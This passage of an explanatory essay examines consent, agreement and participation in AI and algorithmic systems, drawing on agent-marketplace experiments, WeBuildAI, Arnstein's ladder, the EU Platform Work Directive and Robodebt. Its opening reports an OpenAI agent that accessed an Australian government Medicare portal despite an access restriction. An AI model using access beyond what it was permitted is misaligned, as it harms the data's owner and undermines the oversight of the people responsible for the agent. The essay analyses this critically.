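No instruction from OpenAI could have made this access permissible. A company can authorize an agent to use the company's own computers and accounts, but it cannot give the agent rights over a government's files, because it has none itself. Under Apeiron and colleagues' procedure, the agent would have had to identify the files' owner, ask for consent, and accept a refusal as final.

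A government that publishes statistics invites people to read them, and presumably lets them use software to do so. Permission is less clear when a file has no access restriction but no public page links to it, though an agent might reasonably treat that file as public too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Medicare agent, because it had already encountered a restriction.

OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". This may affect how much blame the company deserves, but the models still lacked permission. If OpenAI ratified the actions afterwards, it would only be accepting responsibility for them, since only the government could waive its own complaint. The government has set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime.

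The government also had no chance to object at the time. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox for disclosures. The company said it spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the investigation will examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

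## Agreement among AI agents and what it does not show

At the Medicare portal, an AI agent acted without permission from anyone who could give it. The agents at the loading bay agreed completely, but the residents still lost sleep. Agreement between agents does not show that the people affected consented, although an accepted offer between people is usually good evidence that both sides did.

Suppose the bakery and the furniture shop also share a storeroom with one heating dial, numbered from 0 to 10. The bakery's agent aims for 2 to keep the butter cool, and the furniture shop's agent aims for 8 so that varnish dries. A cleaner works there every evening and has no agent. On Monday morning the dial is at 5, and it could have got there in several ways.

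| Route to 5 | What happened | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain | The agents traded offers and met in the middle | Each agent accepted 5 |
| Convention | The agents kept undoing each other's changes until both left the dial alone | Neither agent expects to gain by moving it |
| Optimum | The building's control software calculated the setting with the lowest total loss | 5 is best for the weights someone entered |
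| Consent | Both owners and the cleaner knew what 5 would mean for them and freely agreed | These three people permit it |

The dial shows the same setting however the agents reached agreement. A bargain binds an owner only if her agent had authority to make it. A convention involves no offer, and two petrol stations may have reached something like a convention when their software settles on a high price. Of the routes to agreement, only the last includes the cleaner.

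### How the weights decide who loses

An optimum can look like a neutral answer because it comes out of a calculation. Suppose the control software measures each shop's loss as a weight multiplied by the squared distance between the setting and that shop's target:

loss = weight × (setting − target)²

In Farzulla's model of a shared setting, total loss is lowest at the weighted average of the targets. If the bakery has a target of 2 and a weight of 1, and the furniture shop has a target of 8 and a weight of 3, that average is (1 × 2 + 3 × 8) ÷ 4, or 6.5.

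| Weights (bakery, furniture shop) | Best setting | Bakery's loss | Furniture shop's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 6.5 | 20.25 | 6.75 |
| 1 and 9 | 7.4 | 29.16 | 3.24 |
| 10 and 10 | 5 | 90 | 90 |

Each setting is optimal for its own weights. Moving from 5 to 6.5 more than doubles the bakery's loss, although the bakery's target and weight have not changed. If nobody asked the bakery's owner about the weights, calling 6.5 "optimal" gives her no reason to accept it.

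Economists often use a weaker standard that needs no weights. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Stastny et al. use roughly this definition for organisations that deploy learning systems with partly conflicting goals. The standard rules out 9, since both shops would prefer 8. But every setting from 2 to 8 is Pareto-optimal, because any move between them helps one shop and hurts the other. Any setting strictly between 2 and 8 is also the optimum for some pair of weights, so a manager who already wants 7.4 can get it by entering weights of 1 and 9.

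Some weights are easier to defend than others. If the owners agreed to weight the shops by the value of the stock they keep in the storeroom, they would have authorized the procedure even if one of them disliked the result. But weights, like rewards, may have no connection to anyone's real stake. The software includes only the shops, so the cleaner has a weight of zero without anyone having to enter it.

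### What a weaker agent costs

Bargaining also favours one side, even though nobody enters weights. Someone who can wait, or who has another offer, usually gets better terms. Skill matters too, and a principal who bargains through an AI agent depends on the skill of the model behind it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters when AI agents trade people's real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its own employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging platform. Employees could not approve or stop any deal.

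Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know how the copies differed or which one would determine the real exchanges.

Employees with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, the Opus seller got $3.64 more on average. Opus buyers paid about $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same item. The median price was $12, so these gaps matter. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A second estimate of the Opus sellers' advantage, based on all four markets, was $2.68. Anthropic cautions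 that this estimate and the one for buyers may be too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The financial losses for principals with weaker agents were hypothetical, because the deals that counted were made in one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic concluded that the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, employees gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

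But a survey of 28 people can detect only a strong preference. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the Opus result for a standard test at the 5% level to rule out chance. They also ranked whole bundles of goods, so someone might have preferred the Haiku bundle because it included a lamp she liked, even if she overpaid for it. The survey does show that the disadvantage wasn't obvious, even to employees who could compare the results of all four markets. A customer in a real market would see only the deal her own agent had made.

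The employees had agreed to let agents trade for them without approval, so the deals were within their permission. But they didn't know which model would represent them, and the model affected the price more than their own instructions did. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell their items. Their items fetched about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices, and as buyers they paid no less. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

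The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. Price gaps could be larger between strangers, or between a consumer and a company that can afford a better model. Even among colleagues, a person's satisfaction with a deal their agent made is weak evidence that the deal was good for them.

### Deals that satisfy nobody

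An agent can also fail its principal by choosing the wrong partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market where customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and talk to those businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and her agent has to find the restaurant that offers both at the lowest price.

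The researchers measured each customer's benefit as the value of having her whole request met, minus the price. They set that value at twice the average price of the items, so a customer whose meal costs $15 on average values it at $30. If her agent pays $14 at a restaurant that meets every requirement, she gains $16. If it pays $12 at one without outdoor seating, she gets no value and loses $12. Both agents accepted the deal in either case, so the two deals would look equally successful if we only counted completed deals.

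When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14b, a smaller open model, did badly in both conditions, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

The models made worse choices when they received longer lists of search results. When the list grew from 3 results to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. An agreement reached this way may therefore reflect little more than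 which restaurant replied first.

The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may choose better. No real customers took part, so it is unknown whether principals would notice the losses.

### Conventions that nobody proposed

Agents can settle on a common rule without making any deal. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each pick a name from a shared list. A pair gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to use the same name.

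Some groups leaned towards particular names even though the agents showed no such preference when the researchers tested them individually. A small minority that always used a different name could also get the rest of the group to adopt it. No principals or money were involved, so the experiment can't show whether conventions like these leave anyone worse off. It does show that a group can consistently follow a rule that no member proposed, or that only a few members pushed for.

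An agent may follow a convention only because it would lose more by breaking it alone. If every other shop's agent books deliveries in the order the shops opened, an agent that ignores the order will find the loading bay blocked. Conventions can also determine who gives way to whom. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues study such pecking orders in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An agent at the bottom of one might follow it perfectly without making its principal any better off.

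### An index of friction

If agreement isn't a reliable sign of consent, measuring how much trouble a decision causes might seem a better approach. Farzulla proposes an index of this trouble, called friction:

*F* = *σ*(1 + *ε*) ÷ (1 + *α*)

- *α* (alpha) is *alignment*, the correlation between what the decider and an affected party want across a range of situations. It is 1 when their aims always rise and fall together and approaches −1 when they are opposed.
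- *σ* (sigma) is the party's *stake*, measured against a common reference so that different parties' stakes are comparable.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the *information deficit*, the share of the original uncertainty about the party's preferences that remains after the decider has received its signals. It is 0 when the decider knows them fully and 1 when the decider has learned nothing.

With a stake of 10, an alignment of 0 and full information, *F* is 10. If the decider knows nothing about the party's preferences, *F* doubles to 20. With perfect alignment, the same loss of information raises *F* from 5 to 10. The formula implies that ignorance does less damage when the decider and the party want the same thing. That is plausible, since a friend who orders your meal without asking will do little harm if she shares your tastes.

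Farzulla chose the formula's shape to express expectations like these, and didn't derive it from the consent principle or from data. An earlier version of Farzulla's *Axiom of Consent* presented *F* as predicting how difficult coordination would be. It also argued that arrangements with less friction last longer, so those that respect consent would tend to prevail. The August 2026 version drops the first claim and makes the second depend on strict assumptions. It acknowledges that a coercive arrangement can last because people have no way out.

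### How the index did in a test

The first claim failed in Farzulla's own companion study, which used reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Agents raised or lowered several shared numbers, and each agent lost reward in proportion to the squared distance between those numbers and its own targets. The experiment varied how similar the agents' targets were, how much noise obscured what they observed, and the scale of their rewards.

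The outcome was the *reward gap*, the difference between the reward the agents would get if each could reach its own targets and the reward they actually got. In the more careful tests, the agents had stopped learning and started from positions they hadn't trained on.

*F* predicted the gap less accurately than a model that estimated a separate effect for each factor. The formula also implies that noise should matter less as the agents' targets become more similar, but in the experiment it mattered more.

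A narrower result held up: agents with similar targets had smaller gaps when they moved the same values, and the effect grew with the number of values they shared. That fits the storeroom example, where the preferred settings of 2 and 8 conflict only because the shops share one dial. Part of the gap is also unavoidable. With equal weights, the shops lose 9 each even at the best setting, and learning cannot change that.

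The test is less informative about the three ingredients than their names suggest. Correlated targets stand in for alignment, but alignment depends on everything the agents' rewards cover and on which situations come up. Noisy observations differ from uncertainty about what somebody wants. The reward scale is the weakest proxy, because multiplying both shops' weights by ten raises each loss from 9 to 90 by arithmetic alone.

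The test also could not include strong opposition. Four agents can't all be exact opposites, because if A opposes B and B opposes C, then A and C agree. The lowest correlation that every pair among four agents can share is −1/3, while the formula predicts the most extreme friction near −1. Some earlier runs had a worse problem, because the settings labelled as opposition never produced opposed targets.

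Most of the corrected tests were exploratory, because Farzulla designed them after finding such faults. Their results are evidence against *F* as a single predictor in this kind of environment, but its components might still be useful separately if they were measured better. The results are not evidence for or against the consent principle, since the experiment measured neither authorization nor effective voice.

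### Quiet without consent, conflict with it

Even an index that predicted trouble perfectly wouldn't detect consent. Suppose both shops want the dial at 5, and a stranger sets it there. Each shop's loss is zero, but nobody gave the stranger permission. Now suppose the owners and the cleaner freely agree on 5, even though one shop wants 2 and the other wants 8. Each shop's loss is 9, and the owners may complain about it every week, but they have consented.

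Farzulla lists several reasons why a system might run smoothly. People may have authorized it, but they may instead be unable to leave or have too much to lose by objecting. The measure may also miss the conflict. If the furniture shop had locked the storeroom dial in a box, a log of changes to the dial would show no sign of conflict.

*Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* reports an experiment on this problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Agents gathered food in a simple simulated world, and one of them, the "Tyrant", could penalise the others at will. The group still earned high rewards, and standard measures barely distinguished it from a group of equals. A separate index of how often agents gave way to credible threats showed the difference.

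The effect of a threat is harder to isolate when agents communicate in words. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found that agents that threatened others usually argued their case as well, so it was hard to attribute an approval to the threat.

None of this justifies assuming that every quiet system hides resistance. If an auditor could explain any calm as suppressed dissent, no evidence could prove her wrong, so Farzulla asks for independent signs of suppression. An auditor could look for them by removing the penalty and seeing what changes. If agents that used to give way to the Tyrant start competing for its food, the threat was probably part of the reason they gave way. Similarly, the management company could let residents complain anonymously and compare the number of complaints with the number it received when they had to give their names. Few complaints under both arrangements would make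 fear a less likely explanation, but they wouldn't amount to consent.

Conflict also doesn't show whether people consented. People who have authorized a decision can still find it burdensome or argue about how to carry it out, and agents with full authority can fail because the task is hard. If the bakery's owner complains that 5 is too warm for butter, she may only be describing a drawback of a compromise she accepted. But if she complains that the dial was supposed to go down to 3 in summer, she is disputing what she agreed to, and someone has to check the terms.

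## Taking part in setting the rules

The storeroom's owners can dispute the terms of their agreement because they negotiated it. The benefits claimant had no part in choosing the threshold of 70, and the residents above the loading bay learned of the timetable only when the lorry arrived. Both needed a say before the rules took effect. But organisations use "participation" for many things, from a notice in a stairwell to a vote that binds them.

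### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted such practices into eight rungs by how much power they give people over the result. She was writing about American city programmes. The table applies each rung to the loading bay.

| Rung | How the management company treats the residents | Who can change the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Puts two of them on a committee so it can print their names on the timetable | Company |
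| 2. Therapy | Offers them a class on sleeping better | Company |
| 3. Informing | Hangs a notice in the stairwell | Company |
| 4. Consultation | Sends round a survey | Company |
| 5. Placation | Gives one resident a seat on a board of seven | Company, after hearing her advice |
| 6. Partnership | Needs the residents' agreement for any slot before seven | Both together |
| 7. Delegated power | Gives residents most of the seats on the board that sets early slots | Mainly the residents |
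| 8. Citizen control | Hands over the loading bay | Residents |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The biggest step is from the fifth rung, placation, to the sixth, partnership, because below partnership the company can listen to everyone and still issue the timetable it had already planned.

The ladder measures power, not fairness. If the residents ran the loading bay, they could ban every delivery, and the shops couldn't stop them. Partnership probably suits this case better than the top rung.

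### A rule for sharing out food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that can use it, and volunteers deliver the food. Its staff used to match each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas can get less food. How many extra minutes volunteers should drive to reach a poorer area is a value judgement that no calculation can settle.

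Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked people involved in the charity to settle this trade-off. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations built 23 models of their own preferences over a year:

1. The researchers selected factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation.
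2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. A program inferred how much weight that person gave each factor.
3. Participants who stayed on also wrote a scoring rule of their own, with points for each factor.
4. They answered 50 new questions, saw where each of their two models disagreed with them, and chose the one that represented them better.
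5. For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule combines the rankings, and a member of staff chooses from the top twelve.

In the models from step 2, an organisation's score is a weighted sum, β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a factor and each β is the weight the program inferred. The model for a volunteer who hates long drives would have a large negative weight on travel time.

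Under the Borda rule, the lowest-ranked of *m* options gets 0 points, the one above it gets 1, and so on up to *m* − 1 for the top-ranked option. Participants also proposed how much each group's votes should count, giving an average of 46% to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The table shows how these weights would work for an invented donation with three possible recipients.

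| Group | Votes | Ranking | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter, club, pantry | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry, club, shelter | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Club, shelter, pantry | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | Club, pantry, shelter | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 130 | 59 |

The club wins because no group puts it last. If only first choices counted, the shelter would win with 46 votes.

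Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3. Participants justified this by saying the staff knew the whole operation. That is a good reason to listen to staff, but weighting votes by knowledge gives more power to people who may not have the most at stake.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished rule on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But the rule was being compared with overworked staff, who each handled over 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whatever was convenient. Picking recipients at random spread the food even more evenly than the rule did. Experts working alone might have written an equally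 good rule, so the simulation doesn't show that participation caused the improvement.

Taking part changed what people knew about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the volunteers' models that some did not. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The people who eat the food perhaps had the largest stake, but they took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought recipients knew too little about how deliveries worked to weigh the trade-offs. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Those who did take part reached something like the ladder's partnership level in deciding how to rank organisations.

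A method that takes four or five sessions per person won't work for a whole city. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a less demanding method. Before an algorithm divides a public budget, citizens vote online on how much of the money should follow individual votes and how heavily each policy field should count. Their votes set these parameters directly, although someone still has to choose which parameters to put to a vote.

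### Public input into an AI model's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans could propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it.

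About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024, Anthropic chose a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for Claude 3.

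OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025 for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those the Spec implied. Where the two differed, it amended some passages and left others alone. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution after seeking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. All three exercises belong on the consultation rung because the company decided what to do with the input in each case.

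*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes two ways company-run participation exercises leave people out. The participants may not represent everyone affected, especially when new uses for a model keep appearing. The company also sets the agenda and can exclude any question that threatens its business. The paper cites interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that laboratories mostly ask the public for quick comments on narrow questions and seldom involve people in deciding what to build.

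Giving everyone an equal vote can also fail a small group with a lot at stake. If only its members suffer a certain form of harassment, a rule against it may never win wide support.

A company has reasons to keep the final say, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs more democracy of this kind. A thousand Americans can't authorize rules for users in Kenya, and a majority could vote for a rule that makes a model dangerous. These problems justify limits on what a vote can decide, but a company could publish the limits in advance and let the vote bind it on everything else.

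People can also contribute parts of a system instead of opinions about it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) argues that people who contribute component models have a legitimate claim to a say in how others use the whole system. But the researchers assembled and ran their test systems themselves, and they acknowledge that this wasn't collective governance. Contributing a part gives someone control over the system only if the other contributors can't go on without it.

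### Bargaining over the algorithm

Unlike survey participants, workers can put pressure on a company by stopping work together. If enough couriers log off on a Friday evening, the platform loses money and has a reason to negotiate over how its software treats them.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. It entitles workers' representatives, such as trade unions, to be informed and consulted about the software that assigns work, influences pay or suspends accounts.

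| What representatives can demand | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|
| A detailed description of each system, including its main parameters and their relative importance | Before the platform uses it, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
| Consultation on introducing a system or changing it substantially | The platform still decides |
| Help from an expert of their choice | The platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate |
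| Involvement in evaluating how the system's decisions affect workers | At least every two years |
| A copy of the platform's data-protection assessment | The platform must also ask for workers' views when it prepares the assessment |
| A private channel for contact with workers | The platform may not monitor it |

The directive doesn't give representatives a veto. Suppose a delivery firm has 400 workers in one country, and a courier's priority for new orders depends partly on the share of orders she accepts. The firm wants to raise the weight of this acceptance rate from 10% to 30%. It has to tell the union beforehand and discuss the change, and the union can hire a statistician at the firm's expense. Even if the statistician finds that parents who turn down late orders would lose a fifth of their income, the firm can still go ahead.

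A collective agreement could give the union more power, for example by forbidding the firm to change the weights without the union's consent. That would move the couriers from consultation to partnership. The directive tells governments to encourage collective bargaining, but a union has to be strong enough to win such a clause. German law already gives some employees a stronger right. Their elected works council has a say in whether the employer can introduce technology that monitors staff, and if the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to a conciliation committee.

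Some platform workers have no right to be consulted. The directive doesn't extend this right to self-employed people, whose representatives can demand information about the systems only to protect those people's personal data. If employees have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them of planned systems and changes. A courier's employment status therefore affects whether she has a right to be consulted. The directive presumes that she is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work. Spain introduced a presumption of employment for platform workers in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

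Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements. A few days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight states, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

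The drafting of these national laws is another chance to be heard. ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* reports that in Estonia, the researcher Kaire Holts observed strong lobbying by one platform company and said that platform workers had no representatives in the debate. ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, though, mentions unions among those in dispute over the draft. It also says that Wolt, a delivery company, wanted an exemption from the duties on algorithmic management wherever compliance would reveal trade secrets or pricing logic. With such an exemption, a union might have to bargain over pay without knowing how the app calculates it.

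### Letting a model speak for people

In WeBuildAI, participants' models voted on each donation for them. On 50 new questions, the models that learned from participants' earlier answers predicted their choices 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for their hand-written rules and 50% for guessing. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% for one participant to 56% for another, whose hand-written rule scored 80%.

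*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a forerunner that used people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, expected much of the noise in such models to cancel out when the system combined them. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. Suppose 55 of 100 residents oppose an early lorry and 45 support it. If the models misread 20% of each side, they predict 53 opponents and 47 supporters, which is still a majority against. If they misread 20% of the opponents and none of the supporters, they predict 44 opponents and 56 supporters, which is a majority in favour. A model that has learned to be agreeable might err in this way.

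Language models can now stand in for particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers on a long social survey. The participants themselves repeated only about 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the researchers scored the simulations at 85% (69 divided by 81). Accuracy differed between political groups by about 8 percentage points, down from about 12 when the model was given only demographic details. A stand-in that gets three answers in ten wrong could easily vote the wrong way on the question that matters most to the person it represents.

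Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group instead of answering for its members. Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements the group might endorse. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the winner of this simulated vote. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so this was a modest standard to beat. Members could read the statement and object to it, but no government or company had promised to act on it.

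A model can predict a person's choices accurately without representing their views. One WeBuildAI participant, who ran a shelter and food pantry, rejected a learned model that matched 90% of his answers in favour of his own rule, which matched 76%. He felt the rule represented him better because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member's rule favoured poorer areas, but her answers favoured short drives. She chose the model based on her answers because she thought travel time mattered more in practice.

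Two participants decided what their models would represent, much as a principal instructs an agent. Eight others left before the session where people compared their models, but the final rule still included models built from their early answers. Those models may have been accurate, though the people they represented never checked how the models voted.

A simulation built without the person's knowledge is even further from being her voice. Like hypothetical consent, it may show what she would say, but she hasn't said it. It also covers only the questions someone thought to ask. A real resident might say, without being asked, that she can sleep through the alarm but the lorry's headlights wake her baby. The management company could sensibly use simulated residents to prepare for a meeting, as long as it still met the real ones.

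### Participation for show

Arnstein reproduced a French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". She objected that participation without power lets those in charge claim to have considered everyone while nothing changes. There is evidence of this in software too. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review by Corbett and others that found many participatory AI projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

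In 2012 Facebook held a user vote on new policies, one of which would abolish such votes. About 670,000 people took part, and 88% of them opposed the changes. But the result was binding only if 30% of all users voted, roughly 300 million people, so Facebook went ahead. The turnout rule reduced what looked like delegated power to consultation, and participants' effective voice, which *L* is meant to measure, was close to zero.

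People can also stop a system without being invited to take part. Officials in Boston planned to use an algorithm to set school start times, partly to reduce racial disparities, but dropped it after residents objected that it ignored things that mattered to them. Their protest had more effect than many formal consultations, though it came after the developers had done the work. Protests can also favour people with time to organise, who may not be the ones with the most at stake.

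The disability principle in Claude's constitution and the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec show that consultation can influence a system. They are weaker evidence that participants had power, because each company was free to adopt only what it liked. A better test of power is whether participants could have forced a change the organisation didn't want. An organisation could give them that power by announcing beforehand which parts of the system are open to change, what result it will treat as binding and what turnout it requires. If it keeps the final say, it can still publish the proposals it rejected and explain why.

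Consultations that produce no results can also make later ones harder. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeating them may cause "participation fatigue". Some people may also deliberately skip later ones, and *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can itself be a form of participation.

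## Challenging a decision afterwards

People who had no part in writing a rule may still be able to object when someone applies it to them. *Contestation* means challenging a decision, or the rule behind it, by appealing to someone who can change it.

The benefits claimant whose score of 82 led to a suspension needs five things to contest it:

1. *Notice.* She has to know that software scored her claim, which her letter doesn't mention.
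2. *Reasons she can act on.* "Your claim is under review" gives her nothing to dispute, but "our records show that you moved twice this year" does.
3. *A reviewer who can change the result.* The second caseworker can restart her payments but can't change the score, so the same thing could happen next month.
4. *A remedy in time.* If her rent is due on Friday and the office pays her in six weeks, she can win her appeal and still lose her flat.
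5. *A route from single errors to the rule that caused them.* If the model penalises everyone with several jobs, her successful appeal should lead someone to check the model as well as her file.

A claimant might contest the outcome, for example because the office has mixed up her address with someone else's. Or she might contest the use of the scoring system, because she thinks moving house should not count against anyone. A caseworker can correct an address, but only the council or a court could stop the scoring. If the appeals form covers only mistakes in the file, a claimant whose file is accurate will seem to have no case.

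### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her A$26,000 income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would therefore flag A$1,000 as possibly unreported in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported zero.

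Before Robodebt, officials reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked the employer for information. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that the new scheme instead required recipients to disprove the figure. If they didn't reply, or the department found their answer unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money and added a 10% "recovery fee".

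The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Many recipients had to find payslips and bank statements that were several years old, although the department had the power to demand them itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The letters did not explain how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they did not include a telephone number.

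The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The law required the department to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight, so debts based only on averaged income had no proper basis.

Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. But the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and the department did not appeal against the ones it lost. Internal advice in May 2018 was not to bring one appeal because the appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Recipients who won could escape their own debts, but the department went on averaging other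 people's incomes.

The head of the department's appeals branch later testified that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. That may be true, but somebody could have sorted the decisions by subject. The tribunal's 545 or so decisions on averaging also covered only a small fraction of the people affected, about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt, though others may have persuaded the department to drop a debt earlier.

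In its July 2023 report, a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to call witnesses, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The commission found that in 2014 government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging. The proposal that went to Cabinet nevertheless left out the legal risks and contained a false claim that officials would not change how they assessed income.

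The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear path to review and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also recommended pausing debt recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. A pause would have helped Robodebt's victims far sooner than the courts did. A settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million, and a second in June 2026 provided up to A$548.5 million more. The last individually assessed payments are due by the end of July 2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. The second settlement also covers close relatives who became psychiatrically ill after a death to which a debt had materially contributed.

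Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. Its successor must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications and report systemic problems to ministers, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou, a judge and then president of the old tribunal, believed that these powers and duties would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. He also acknowledged that a department could sometimes avoid a ruling from the new tribunal's senior panel. One obvious way would be to drop each problematic debt before the panel heard the case.

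### One lawsuit against a whole system

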